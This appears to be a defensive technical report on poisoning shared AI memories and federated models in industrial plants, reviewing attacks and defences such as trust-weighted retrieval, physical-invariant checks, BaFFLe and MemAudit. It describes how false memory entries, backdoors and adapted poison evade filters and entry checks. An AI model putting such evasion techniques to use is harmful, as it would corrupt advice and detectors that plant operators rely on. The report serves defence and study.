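An agent that only gives advice needs protection earlier, when the search chooses which notes the agent will read. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi's company develops.

The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the answer to each question appears somewhere in a long chat history. For each question, Karunanidhi added three short conversations containing a false answer in ordinary language. These 360 entries made up 1.2% of the memory, and accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300.

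The figure of 1.2% understates the size of the attack. The search returned 15 entries per question, and on average three of them (20%) were false, which were all the false entries that existed for that question. A false entry always ranked first. The attacker also knew the questions and could imitate their wording. As in the nearest-neighbour detectors, a few false records in the right place outweighed many correct ones elsewhere.

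The content filter in Aegis rejected none of the 360 entries, although it catches 83% of instructions hidden in outside material.

Aegis also takes origin into account when it ranks search results. Its score is a weighted sum, of which two terms matter here:

score = w_s · similarity + w_t · trust

The similarity between an entry and the question is at most 1. Trust is 0.7 for internal entries and 0 for untrusted ones. By default, w_s is 0.60 and w_t is 0.15.

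Suppose a true internal note has a similarity of 0.50 to the question. The false entries were typically 0.32 more similar, so a false note would have 0.82. With the default weights, the false note ranks higher, scoring 0.492 to the true note's 0.405. If w_s is 0.45 and w_t is 0.35, the true note ranks higher, by 0.470 to 0.369. But it would also outrank an untrusted note that matches the question perfectly, which would score 0.45.

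The table shows the accuracy of the answers in four versions of the memory.

| Contents of the memory | Origin ignored | Default weight | Higher weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison, all entries internal | 0.850 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Poison is the only untrusted material | 0.300 | 0.317 | 0.475 |
| Poison and harmless untrusted entries | 0.317 | Not reported | 0.700 |
| No poison, but the true evidence is untrusted | 0.858 | Not reported | 0.042 |

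The default weight made no statistically significant difference, but the higher weight helped when the true evidence was internal. The 0.700 is inflated because none of the harmless untrusted entries contained evidence that the agent needed, and removing them also removed distractions. When the evidence was untrusted, the search never returned it. In 96% of those cases the agent said it didn't know the answer, which is better than giving a wrong bearing limit but makes the memory almost useless.

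The higher weight didn't exclude all the poison either. When poison was the only untrusted material, it still filled 8.8% of the search results, or about 1.3 of 15 entries. The false entries got through because they imitated the questions, while genuine untrusted evidence didn't imitate them and disappeared from the results completely.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works well in a score of this form, because any weight strong enough to suppress a well-phrased false entry will also suppress true entries from untrusted sources. The arithmetic supports this, but Karunanidhi tested only two settings with one memory system.

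### Why one design succeeds and the other fails

TMA-NM and the ranking in Aegis both rely on labels of origin, but Louck counted harmful actions, while Karunanidhi counted correct answers. TMA-NM was not meant to stop an agent from repeating a false statement, so its 0% result doesn't show that it would have preserved accuracy in Karunanidhi's test.

The designs also treat doubtful information differently. TMA-NM can keep it in memory and ask the user for confirmation before an action. The ranking in Aegis has no confirmation step, so entries with low scores do not appear. If all the evidence for an action came from outside, TMA-NM would often have to interrupt the user, whereas Aegis would hide the evidence without telling the user.

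A shared maintenance log resembles this last case. Aegis treats tool output and entries from other agents as untrusted by default. With the higher weight, a plant could overlook the notes from the other nine plants, which are the reason for sharing the log.

Karunanidhi suggests limiting the number of untrusted entries in each search result instead of lowering their scores, but has not built or tested this. A limit of three out of 15 would have let in all the poison in the experiment. A limit of one would reduce it, but if the true evidence is also untrusted, the false entry would probably take the one place open to untrusted entries because it resembles the question more closely.

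## Integrity baselines for data, models and memory

A record of origin shows which plant or document a number came from, but not whether the number is right. To check that, a plant needs an integrity baseline, a known-good reference to compare data, models or memory entries against. Four kinds are useful, and someone has to keep each one free of contamination.

| Baseline | What it can reveal | What it misses | Who has to keep it clean |
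|---|---|---|---|
| Physical laws | Sensor data that contradict one another | False data that obey the laws, and anything the plant doesn't measure | Engineers who derive the rules or choose the recordings to fit them to |
| Held-out tests | A model that has become worse at something in the test | Backdoors whose trigger is not in the test | Whoever collects and labels the test examples |
| Hashes and approved snapshots | Any change since approval | Errors that were already there at approval | Whoever approves the snapshot |
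| Limits for safe behaviour | Readings or actions outside the permitted range | Harmful values inside the range | Process and safety engineers |

### Conservation of mass in a tank

A process invariant is a physical relation that holds in normal operation. For example, the change in a tank's water level has to match the flows in and out.

Over a short time Δt, the inflow Q_in adds a volume of Q_in · Δt, and the outflow Q_out removes Q_out · Δt. If the tank has the same cross-section A at every height, dividing the difference by A gives the change in level:

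ΔL = (Δt/A) · (Q_in − Q_out)

Suppose a tank has a cross-section of 2 m², and 1.5 litres per second flow in while 0.5 flow out. In five seconds the tank gains 5 litres and the level rises by 2.5 mm. In one of the recorded attacks on the SWaT water plant, the attacker lowered a level reading by 1 mm per second while the tank was filling. The same attack on the example tank would lower the reading by 5 mm in five seconds, leaving it 7.5 mm below the level predicted from the flows.

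A similar rule applies to pumps and valves. A running pump should pass roughly its usual flow, and a stopped pump should pass none. The rule doesn't apply while a pump is starting or stopping, because the flow takes a moment to settle.

Engineers can derive such rules from a plant's drawings. Nijsse and colleagues instead used a program that fits the rules to recordings of normal operation. For each tank, it looks for flow meters whose readings predict the change in level, and adds a constant for leaks and sensor bias. The tolerance is 1.5 times the error that only 0.1% of normal records exceed.

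### Checking data before they enter training

In September 2026, Nijsse and colleagues turned these invariants into an entry check for federated learning. The aggregator accepts a client's update only if the client's training data pass the check. A record fails if it breaks any invariant by more than the tolerance, and the dataset fails if more than 1% of its records fail. In the main experiment, each client had 4,734 records taken five seconds apart, so the check allowed up to 47 failing records, or about four minutes of data out of six and a half hours.

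They tested the check on three water systems: SWaT; WADI, a physical model of a distribution network; and BATADAL, a simulation of a city's network. The clients jointly trained an autoencoder to detect attacks. Three of ten clients were compromised on SWaT and WADI, and two of five on BATADAL. On SWaT, the researchers combined the check with seven aggregation rules: plain averaging, median, trimmed mean, norm clipping, Krum, FLTrust and FoolsGold.

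All clients in a test received data from the same plant, recorded at different times. The experiment therefore represents a company with several identical sites and provides little evidence about plants with different equipment.

The compromised clients presented false data as normal operation. Some replayed recordings of real attacks, and others fabricated data in which each sensor's values looked plausible alone but not in combination, for example by shifting the pump states five minutes relative to the flows. The main measure was recall for the attacks that the poison was meant to hide, which is the share of those attacks' records that the shared detector still caught.

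None of the 25 honest datasets failed the check, and in the worst of them, 0.51% of the records broke an invariant. With so few datasets, the true rate of false rejections could still be as high as 11%, and they came from only three systems. The 1% limit leaves little room for adjustment. At 0.5%, the check rejected an honest client, and at 2%, it admitted nearly all the data from attackers who had adapted to it.

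The check rejected every fabricated dataset that the compromised clients used. In a separate test on short stretches of data, it wrongly admitted 3% of the WADI stretches with shifted pump states and 23.5% of those with all flows 30% too high. The program had found no reliable tank balance for WADI.

Four of the seven aggregation rules admitted between 73% and 100% of the updates trained on false data. Plain averaging, the median and norm clipping admitted 100% because they never exclude a client, so their loss of recall is more informative. Recall fell by 6.0 to 8.6 percentage points under plain averaging, 4.2 to 6.2 under the median and 2.7 to 6.5 under norm clipping. FoolsGold, the fourth rule, admitted every update from clients that had optimised their false values. FLTrust limited the loss of recall to 2.0 points or less, but it needs a clean root dataset.

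When clients trained on honest data and then manipulated the update, the entry check admitted all of them. These attacks reduced recall by up to 8.8 points under plain averaging. A federation therefore needs both an entry check for the data and a robust rule for combining the updates.

### Attackers who respect the invariants

Nijsse and colleagues also simulated attackers who knew every invariant and its tolerance. These attackers changed their false sensor values as little as possible, aiming to have fewer than 0.5% of records break a rule. The table shows the results for replayed attacks on SWaT with nine invariants. It includes only runs in which the original poison had lowered recall by at least one point.

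| Rule | Recall lost to the original poison (points) | Recovered because attackers had to adapt | Recovered with adaptation and the entry check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 11.7 | 59% | 82% |
| Median | 6.2 | 50% | 68% |
| Norm clipping | 8.2 | 75% | 92% |
| Trimmed mean | 7.0 | 59% | 77% |
| FLTrust | 2.2 | 47% | 63% |
| FoolsGold | 10.6 | −14% | 5% |
| Krum | 8.4 | 0% | 29% |

Across five of these rules, the system recovered an average of 78% of the lost recall (95% confidence interval 57 to 97%). Adaptation alone accounted for 55%, because the changes that made the false data acceptable also weakened the poison. The check still admitted 63% of the adapted datasets, so on average it excluded only about one of the three attackers.

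The detector was poor at recognising the targeted attacks even before poisoning. Under plain averaging with no poisoning, it caught an average of 19.8% of the records from these attacks across all 20 runs. Replay poisoning reduced this to 13.3%, and the entry check raised it to 18.6%.

The 78% is probably also somewhat optimistic. The five rules evidently exclude FoolsGold, for which the check made no reliable difference, and Krum, which admitted no poisoned updates but performed badly because it keeps only one client's update. More importantly, the researchers expanded the set of invariants from five to nine after the five had missed a ten-hour attack in the test data. With five invariants, recovery was 58%, not significantly more than the 48% from adaptation alone.

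The attackers could also have been more careful. In one adapted dataset, a flow meter read −62 m³ per hour, which a simple range check would have rejected. An attacker who avoided such values might keep more of the poison's effect.

### Processes that an invariant cannot check

An invariant can only check quantities the plant measures. The nine invariants detected 20 of the 35 attacks in the SWaT recordings, and the original five detected 12. On WADI, seven invariants detected only 3 of 14 attacks, because the network doesn't measure how much water its consumers draw.

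Nijsse and colleagues deliberately included a testbed with a boiler and a steam turbine, where they expected the method to fail. The program found no usable rules for pumps or valves and only three weak balances, and the check admitted everything. Conservation of mass also cannot be used to check photographs of steel surfaces, so plants that share an inspection model need other baselines.

Even in a well-metered water plant, false data can satisfy the invariants. Cutting genuine recordings into pieces and rearranging them violated an invariant in at most 0.36% of the records, all of them where two pieces met. Detecting such rearrangement requires a record of the data's origin, such as signed daily archives.

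### Proving compliance without revealing the data

Plants join a federation to keep their data private, so they would not want to send it to the aggregator for checking. Nijsse and colleagues therefore built a version of the check that uses zero-knowledge proofs. Each client commits to 1,024 records, the server picks 32 at random, and the client proves that at most one of the 32 breaks an invariant.

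Producing the proof took 12 seconds and 3.8 GB of memory on an Apple M3 Pro computer. The proof is 806 bytes, and the server checks it in 0.29 seconds. The time would hardly matter, but many industrial controllers would have too little memory and need a separate computer.

Honest data passed the proof in 98.5% of trials. If ten honest plants each have a 1.5% chance of failing, at least one will miss its turn in about 14% of rounds, which does little harm. The proof caught 99.8% of the false data that attackers had not adapted.

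The sample is much weaker than the full check against adapted data. The full check excluded some adapted datasets at a limit of 1% but almost none at 2%, so most of the excluded ones must have had between 1% and 2% bad records. If 2% of a dataset's records are bad, a random sample of 32 will contain at most one bad record about 87% of the time, and the dataset will pass. Nijsse and colleagues measured the 78% recovery with the full check, but the private version would probably recover little more than the 55% that comes from adaptation.

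An attacker can also avoid the check by committing to honest data and training on something else, because nothing ties the update to the committed records. Proofs that cover the training itself would close this gap but still require a lot of computation. Nijsse and colleagues suggest spot checks instead, in which a client reveals its data in selected rounds and an auditor repeats the training. Remote attestation might also help if the approved software trains only on committed data.

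The proof also has two practical drawbacks. It doesn't show which rule a failing plant broke, and the published part contains the invariants' coefficients, which reveal something about how the plant is built.

### Testing a model class by class

An operator who cannot check other plants' data can still test the shared model on labelled examples that no client used for training. The result depends on how the operator summarises the model's performance on those examples.

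Suppose a test has 1,000 images, 20 of which show a certain kind of crack. The old model recognises 19 of them, a recall of 95%. A poisoned model recognises only 4, a recall of 20%. If nothing else changes, the new model makes 15 more errors in 1,000 images, and overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 percentage points. The same result follows from multiplying the class's share of the images by its loss of recall:

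0.02 × (95 − 20) = 1.5

Operators should test each class separately. A fall in overall accuracy from 97% to 95.5% might look like ordinary variation between rounds, but a fall from 19 to 4 recognised cracks is hard to miss.

The same masking can happen within a class. If a tenth of the crack images were taken in poor light and recall fell to 20% only for those, recall for the whole class would still be 87.5%. The backdoor in the four-client surveillance study, for example, affected only events in low light. A good test therefore also reports results separately for each condition, such as lighting, machine type or operating mode. Of 20 crack images, only two would be in poor light, so the plant should collect a larger share of rare cases than normally occurs.

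Poisoning can damage a detector without lowering its overall score. In the SWaT experiment by Nijsse and colleagues, replay poisoning lowered recall for the targeted attacks by a third, yet the detector's overall F1 score rose from 0.771 to 0.773.

*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) has a randomly chosen group of clients test every new shared model on their private data. Each client compares the model's errors in each class with those of recent models, then votes on whether to accept it. If too many clients object, the server keeps the old model. This works under secure aggregation because the clients examine only the shared model, not individual updates.

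In tests on photographs and handwritten characters, BaFFLe detected up to 100% of backdoor attacks that used model replacement, the method of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. It wrongly rejected fewer than 5% of clean models, which would be fewer than three a year with weekly averaging.

BaFFLe's testing clients had no examples of the backdoor, but they detected it because planting it also changed the model's errors on ordinary images. Detection remained high when attackers adjusted their updates to pass the same test on their own data, because the attackers didn't know what data the other clients had. An attacker who knew more about that data could presumably hide these changes better. BaFFLe assumes that most of the clients in each round are honest, because compromised clients can vote falsely.

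### Approved copies of files and memories

A hash taken at approval is enough to detect changes to files that should stay the same, such as an archive of sensor data or a set of test images. The NSA guidance on AI data security recommends keeping training data in a signed database to which users can only add entries. If the database fails its check before a training run, the operator should stop the run and audit the whole database.

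A shared memory is different because it is supposed to grow. A plant can hash each entry separately, or periodically approve a snapshot and list everything that has changed since. Either method would reveal a change to an old bearing limit from 90 °C to 110 °C. A new entry with the false limit would also appear on the list, but a reviewer would have to recognise it as wrong.

A snapshot can preserve false data if an attacker knows when it will be taken. The NSA guidance describes such an attack on Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its contents at known times twice a month. Someone who edits a page shortly before it is copied can get a false statement into the snapshot before other users correct the page. According to an analysis the guidance cites, attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The suggested remedies are to copy pages in random order or to hold back edits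 until someone has reviewed them.

A company could apply the second remedy to its maintenance log by approving an entry only after a week has passed and an engineer has reviewed it. This would give technicians time to object to a false entry, but useful entries would also take longer to reach the approved copy.

For facts such as a bearing's temperature limit, the best reference is outside the memory, in the manufacturer's data sheet. An agent should not simply follow a stored web link to the data sheet. The NSA guidance warns that people can buy expired web addresses and replace the contents, and that in one case it could cost as little as $60 to poison a dataset effectively this way. If the plant stored a hash of the data sheet when it approved it, its software would detect the replacement.

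### Limits for safe behaviour

A plant can also limit what a model may do, whatever the model has learned. CISA and its partner agencies made this a central request in their December 2025 joint guidance on AI in operational technology. They ask operators to maintain a known good state or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that operators know when to maintain a system or restore it from a backup.

The guidance surrounds these limits with other precautions:

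- Operators should list all AI components, log their inputs and outputs, and give each AI system an identity distinct from those of users and other machines.
- They should define when a process returns to conventional automation or manual control, and prepare for AI failures in their safety and incident plans.
- They should test new systems away from production, eventually with real hardware, and keep people involved in critical decisions.
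- Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

These measures are voluntary, and operators must choose thresholds that suit their own processes. In the guidance's example, a system predicts when equipment will need maintenance, a statistical check flags unusual predictions, and a log records the system's inputs and outputs. A poisoned model that predicts a slightly longer life for every bearing could stay within the thresholds, so they limit the damage but don't reveal every error.

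The guidance also suggests that operators can move from fixed limits to anomaly detection as processes mature. Anomaly detection could catch more complicated faults, but its limits are learned, so an attacker can shift them through training. A plant that adopts it would be safer if it also kept the fixed limits.

The poisoning tests by Kravchik and colleagues on artificial signals illustrate the value of a fixed limit. Normal values lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and their autoencoder was designed so that it could not output values outside −1 to 1. With unlimited time, an attacker could train it to accept almost any false signal inside that wider range, but could never push a signal more than 0.5 above the normal maximum.

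### Poisoning or ordinary drift

Data from an honest plant also move away from a baseline over time. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) distinguishes data drift, in which familiar conditions become more or less frequent, from concept drift, in which the meaning of the data changes. Running a plant at full load more often causes data drift. Fitting heat-resistant bearings can cause concept drift, because 95 °C may no longer be a sign of trouble. Concept drift is harder to notice because the readings may look the same as before.

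Ordinary sensor drift can be large. Nijsse and colleagues found that SWaT's chemical sensors had shifted by up to 18 standard deviations between the seven-day normal recording and the attack recording because of used-up reagents and dirty probes. Removing these sensors and correcting an unrelated scaling fault raised the detector's F1 score from 0.27 to 0.756.

The NSA guidance's rule of thumb, that slow, gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack, is a poor guide for industrial detectors that retrain on new data. The attackers in the studies by Kravchik and colleagues deliberately moved slowly to avoid alarms. Kravchik and Shabtai justify excluding data that raise an alarm from retraining by saying that concept drift is gradual, but an attacker who also works gradually can still get poisoned data into retraining. Drift can also be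 abrupt, as in one of the guidance's own examples, a measurement that switches from miles to kilometres.

Most alarms will be false if poisoning is rare. Suppose a plant has 50 ordinary process changes a year and one poisoning attempt every ten years. A check that catches every attempt but also flags 5% of ordinary changes would raise 2.5 false alarms a year and 0.1 true ones, so about one alarm in 26 would be an attack. CISA asks operators to compare false alarms with the rate of real events in this way. Investigators should expect an innocent cause but still look for evidence of an attack.

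Other measurements can provide that evidence. If a tank really is fuller than usual, its measured inflow and outflow will account for the change, whereas a falsified level reading will not match them. A worn pump also breaks its invariant because it delivers less water than before, but a maintenance record or a portable flow meter can confirm the wear. A second permanent sensor is less helpful. Kravchik and colleagues point out that spare sensors protect against faults but not targeted attacks, because they usually share a location, physical protection and a supplier.

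An aggregator cannot see the clients' data, so, as *Shift Happens* (2025) explains, it has to look for drift in the updates or in limited statistics. *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) proposes a single test that would detect both drifting clients and deliberate attacks without access to the clients' raw data. The test could run every few rounds to save effort. It can identify which plant has changed, but someone at the plant still has to find out why.

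### When the baseline is contaminated

If a baseline updates automatically with new data, poisoned data can shift it. In the earlier tank example, each retraining raised the detector's limit by only 50 mm, but after three retrainings it was 150 mm above the original. A plant should therefore keep at least one baseline that never updates automatically, and change it only when an engineer can give a reason, such as a taller tank.

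In BaFFLe, clients compare each new model with recent ones, so the baseline moves. Andreina and colleagues argue that poison in the first rounds does little lasting harm because the model is changing so quickly that early backdoors disappear almost at once. But a backdoor that grows slowly in a mature model could stay below the voting threshold each time and become part of the reference. Keeping an old, well-tested model for comparison would make the change easier to see.

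Fitted invariants can go wrong more quickly. On SWaT, Nijsse and colleagues set the tolerances using about 14,200 records covering almost 20 hours. Each tolerance depends on the error that only 0.1% of records exceed, so 15 attack records, or 75 seconds of data, are enough to determine it. Suppose the normal error is at most 2 mm, which gives a tolerance of 3 mm. If the records include 20 from the tank attack, with errors of 7.5 mm, the tolerance rises to about 11 mm and the check would miss a repeat of the same attack.

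Engineers can guard against this by comparing the fitted rule with the plant's design. For a tank with a cross-section of 2 m², each additional litre per second of inflow must raise the level by 2.5 mm in five seconds. They can also compare the tolerance with the stated accuracy of the meters.

Recent data are a risky choice for a new baseline. Nijsse and colleagues cite a report by the security company Dragos that ransomware groups spent an average of 42 days inside industrial networks, so a baseline recorded last month could include an intruder's activity. It is safer to record one directly after commissioning or a major inspection, when technicians have just compared the sensors with reference instruments. Test images need similar care. If the same contractor labels both the training and test images, the same mislabelled cracks can appear in both, and the model will pass the test.

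## Scoping shared knowledge and removing contamination

A plant may need weeks to notice that a shared model or memory is contaminated. Scoping restricts which units may write, read or learn from shared knowledge, so it limits how many plants the contamination can reach in that time. It also reduces what plants can learn from one another.

### Groups of similar plants

Clustered federated learning divides clients into groups and trains a separate model for each group. It is usually used to improve accuracy, because a shared model works better for plants with similar equipment. *Clustered Federated Learning for Generalizable FDIA Detection in Smart Grids* (2025) describes versions that group clients by the similarity of their data or by the attacks they face.

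Suppose 20 equal plants form four groups of five. A compromised plant can now corrupt the model used by four other plants instead of 19. But its share of the average rises from 5% to 20%, so those four are more exposed. The groups also stop learning from one another, so if one plant records a rare pump fault, the 15 plants in other groups learn nothing from it.

In one common method, the server sends every group's model to every client. Each client tests the models on its own data, picks the one with the smallest error, and returns its choice together with an update. Tao, Yang and Kulkarni (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning*, point out that malicious clients can name any group they like, so they can all attack the smallest one. The researchers use a median or trimmed mean within each group. For the median, their proof that training still works requires at least

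4α/p < 1/2

Here α is the malicious share of all clients, and p is the share that belongs to the smallest group's honest members. There must therefore be fewer than one-eighth as many malicious clients as honest members in the smallest group, so even one malicious plant requires at least nine honest ones in that group. A median may still work in a group of five, but this proof doesn't cover it. *Robust clustered federated learning against malicious agents* (Ngoh, Pal Majumder and Lingjie, 2024) proves that plain averaging within groups does not converge under attack, while its median-based method does.

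An attacker can also disrupt the grouping. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks with Limited Byzantine Clients in Clustered Federated Learning*, Vo, Ma and colleagues (2025) caused clients with different data to be grouped together, then exploited their differences. The attacks harmed up to 54% of clients and lowered accuracy by as much as 48%. Even when only 0.1% of clients were compromised, about 4% were harmed. Two robust defences, FLTrust and FLAME, did not prevent the damage. Under one grouping method, up to 38% of clients still lost between 18% and 38% of accuracy.

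Grouping can also serve as a defence if it separates attackers from honest clients. *MUDGUARD* (2022) averages updates only within a group and returns the result only to that group, so if the grouping is correct, even a malicious majority would harm only itself. *Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions* (2025) tested several grouping methods on clients whose data contained a subtle backdoor feature. Several of them separated these clients when the data were handwritten digits, but only the paper's own method did so with CIFAR-10 photographs. With an older method, the targeted clients' accuracy was 92% on clean photographs and 40% on photographs with the backdoor feature.

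An attacker is especially hard to separate from honest plants when its data look like theirs. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) reports that clients face a higher risk of infection when their data resemble those of a compromised client. Grouping clients by similarity puts them with the compromised client.

Engineers can assign plants to groups using equipment records, an option that doesn't exist for phones. A compromised plant then couldn't choose its group or distort the grouping, but in a group of five it would still supply a fifth of the average. Grouping also increases the communication needed to hide updates from the server. In Li, Bao and colleagues' *EBS-CFL* (2025), each client's upload grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups.

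### Layers that stay at the plant

Personalised federated learning gives each plant its own model. The plants may share the whole model and then adapt it to their own data, or share some layers and train the others separately.

Qin, Li and Yao (2023), in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, tested six personalisation methods against four backdoor attacks in 600 experiments. Sharing only part of the model made it much more resistant to backdoors, while sharing all of it did not. Yet in the aircraft-engine study by Mitra and colleagues, a backdoor reached honest operators through the shared layers.

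*Lurking in the shadows* (2024) helps explain why the evidence is mixed. In its tests on clothing images, existing backdoor attacks failed against personalised models, whether clients shared all or part of the model. The paper also presents an attack designed to survive personalisation. Some of the resistance seen earlier in personalised models therefore came from testing them with attacks not built for them.

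Keeping layers private also limits the data available to train them. If a plant has recorded only two pump failures, its private layers can learn from only two examples of failure.

### Releasing a model to a few plants first

In a staged release, a few plants run a new model before the others install it. Suppose a contaminated model has a 5% chance per week of causing a noticeable error at each plant. If two plants run it for four weeks, the chance of at least one noticeable error is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. With five pilot plants, it is 64%. Releasing the model to all 20 plants would give the same 64% chance within one week, but every plant would be exposed.

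The calculation assumes that errors occur by chance. It fits a faulty sensor or wrong labels better than a backdoor, because an attacker who controls the trigger can wait until every plant has the model. Pilot plants with different equipment would reveal more kinds of accidental error. Pilot plants can also run the new model alongside the old one and compare the results without acting on them.

The other plants have to use an older model during the four-week test. A federation that averages weekly would also complete four more rounds building on the version under test, so it needs to keep the last approved version in case the test fails.

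### Limits on a shared memory

Separate stores limit who can read a false entry. In the bearing example, the chance that at least one of ten plants would get bad advice was 84% if their agents responded independently. If only three plants with the same fans shared the log, the chance would be 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. But the other seven plants would also lose access to the useful notes, and a smaller store contains fewer correct entries that could outweigh a false one.

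Write permissions limit who can add entries. A separate program has to enforce them because, as Dash and colleagues explain, a language model cannot reliably identify which source supplied which part of an input that combines text from several sources. An agent might therefore share a claim from a supplier's email as if it were the plant's own finding. Strict permissions prevent this, but they also keep out observations from technicians without write access.

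A plant can also require an engineer to review each entry before other plants see it. If ten plants each write 30 entries a day and a review takes two minutes, that is ten hours of work a day. Reviewing only entries that contain limits, settings or procedures would take less time, but a false observation could still get through.

Automatic review can also block legitimate documents. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested a filter called A-MemGuard on ten legitimate regulatory documents. It blocked eight of them, and it missed half of the poisoned entries. Ten documents are a small sample, but a filter with a similar error rate would be useless for a maintenance log.

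Expiry dates limit how long an entry can spread. In the earlier toy calculation, eight units read each false entry and a quarter of them saved a derived note, so each entry produced two more. If entries expired after three readings, each would produce an average of 0.75 more and the error would die out. This works only if a derived note keeps the original's expiry date, because otherwise every copy gets a new expiry period. Expiry also deletes useful knowledge. A note about a pump that fails every five years would expire before anyone needed it, unless an engineer checked and renewed it.

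### A simulated test of quarantine

Quarantine hides a suspicious entry from other agents until someone has checked it. According to Torres and colleagues, there were still few dedicated defences against memory poisoning in July 2026. One comes from a February 2026 preprint, *Memory Poisoning Propagation and Repair Mechanism in Multi-Agent Collaborative Environments*. The study simulated robots working together on 60 tasks, which produced 213,684 memory records, and planted 12,000 poisoned ones.

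The software checks where each record came from and whether it agrees with others, and a trained model estimates the probability that it is poisoned. A further score determines when to intervene:

R = 0.5·P + 0.3·D + 0.2·C

P is the estimated probability of poisoning, D is how far the record has spread, and C is how strongly it conflicts with other knowledge. The software acts when R exceeds 0.75. It mainly isolates records close to the source, and it rewrites records or resolves contradictions further away.

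| Poisoned share of records | Misbehaviour before repair | Misbehaviour after repair | Average steps of spread, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.2% | 1.1% | 2.0 and 0.9 |
| 1% | 6.8% | 1.3% | 2.4 and 1.0 |
| 2% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 3.0 and 1.1 |
| 5% | 15.6% | 2.3% | 3.8 and 1.4 |
| 10% | 24.5% | 4.8% | 5.2 and 2.1 |

Misbehaviour is the share of task runs in which an action differed too much from normal behaviour. In the main test, where about 5% of records were poisoned, the extent of the poison's spread between agents also fell by 78.1%. The average number of steps fell by 63%.

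These are large improvements, but they come from a single simulation. The researchers tested isolation, rewriting and conflict repair together, so the results don't show what quarantine achieves by itself. The software wrongly flagged 2.3% of honest records, or more than 4,000 in a memory of this size. The preprint says the effect on efficiency was minimal but gives no measurements.

Its description also contains inconsistencies. Each task involved four to eight agents, yet the poison reportedly reached up to 11. If P, D and C each range from 0 to 1, R is at most 0.7 for a record that has not spread, so the published formula cannot trigger a repair. A plant would want to isolate such a record before anyone else read it.

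### Stopping the spread while the plant runs

Once operators suspect contamination, they should stop sharing before they look for the cause, by pausing the averaging, refusing new shared models and blocking new entries in the shared memory. They should also copy the stored models, updates and entries before deleting anything, because the investigation will need them. Agents can still read false entries already in the memory, so they should use an approved snapshot or the manufacturer's documents in the meantime.

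Each plant can keep running its last approved model. If that version is also suspect, the plant needs a way to work without it. Maintenance can return to fixed inspection intervals, and people can inspect the parts that a camera model normally checks. This is slower, but it keeps production going.

Besides fallback plans, the joint guidance from CISA and its partners recommends that contracts let the operator switch off AI features and that operators check whether a supplier's product can work on site without a constant cloud connection. The robot fleet described earlier could not, because cloud servers compute its movements. The guidance also recommends one-way data flows out of the plant network, which would make disconnection easier.

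Staff also have to be able to take over from the AI. The guidance warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to operate equipment manually, so a manual fallback may not work if nobody practises it.

### When a bad memory looks like a bad model

Investigators have to find out whether the fault is in the model or in its memory. If they retrain the model but leave a false entry in its memory, the bad behaviour will return. Ahad and colleagues argue that this mistake is likely, because both faults can produce the same outputs.

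In the experiments, three agents wrote financial or medical reports using a shared store with 90 genuine background documents. The attacker added one document that looked like company policy. This document led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers they were supposed to leave out.

Ahad and colleagues then used three existing methods to diagnose 64 failures, all caused by the planted documents. One method attributed every failure to the model. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third classified all 64 as ambiguous. The abstract says that the attribution system confidently attributed all 64 to the model, but only one method did so.

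The paper also proves that a badly behaved model with a clean memory could produce the same logs as a sound model with a poisoned one, so logs alone cannot establish with certainty whether the model or the memory is at fault. They can still help an investigator decide where to look, because in 59 of 65 cases the agent's recorded reasoning cited the planted document as its authority.

There is less evidence that companies are already making this mistake. Ahad and colleagues cite Microsoft's research to say that 31 organisations are caught in a cycle of retraining. But the 31 companies in that research were trying to plant promotional instructions, and were not victims that had misdiagnosed an attack.

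Investigators can use a swap test to tell whether bad advice comes from the model or its memory. They run the suspect model with an approved memory, and an approved model with the suspect memory. If the bad advice appears only with the suspect memory, retraining the model will not help.

### Finding the source

The same idea works for single entries. Ahad and colleagues removed documents one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieved most often, and repeated the task after each removal. If the bad behaviour stopped, they had found the cause. This method identified the planted document in 21 of 24 usable attack scenarios and raised no false alarms in 14 clean ones. In the three failures, the model kept producing patient identifiers after the document was removed, which the researchers attribute to medical vocabulary that had accumulated in its earlier outputs.

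Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, combine removal with a search for contradictions:

score = 0.6 · influence + 0.4 · inconsistency

Influence measures how much the harm decreases when the software removes an entry and replays the incident. Inconsistency measures how strongly the entry contradicts others on similar subjects. MemAudit puts both on a common scale, ranks the entries and removes those with the highest scores.

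Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit against MINJA, the attack that poisons a memory through ordinary questions. The table shows attack success rates. The poisoned share of the memory was 20% for the multiple-choice questions and 15% for shopping, except in the last column, where it was 25% and 24%, respectively.

| Task and model | Before removal | After removal | After removal, with more poison |
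|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70% | 0% | 60% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70% | 10% | 70% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 87% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80% | 0% | 87% |

Deleting the same number of entries at random left success rates between 49% and 87%, so the ranking mattered. Using either half of the score alone left rates between 28% and 50%. DeepSeek's rate after removal is uncertain because the paper gives it as 10% in one place and 0% in another for the same share of poison.

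The method fails abruptly when about a quarter of the memory is poisoned. If five notes give a false bearing limit of 110 °C, removing one leaves four that produce the same bad advice, so none of the five appears to have any influence. The notes also look less inconsistent because they agree with one another. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version of the memory or cleaning the whole store in such cases.

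The good results also depend on the weight of 0.6. With weights of 0.4 or 0.8, 19% to 40% of attacks still succeeded. If Tan and colleagues chose the weight using these tests, MemAudit would probably do worse on a new memory. Harm was also easy to recognise in the tests, for example by an answer label that only the attack produced. A plant would first have to know that 110 °C was wrong, and would need enough records to replay the incident.

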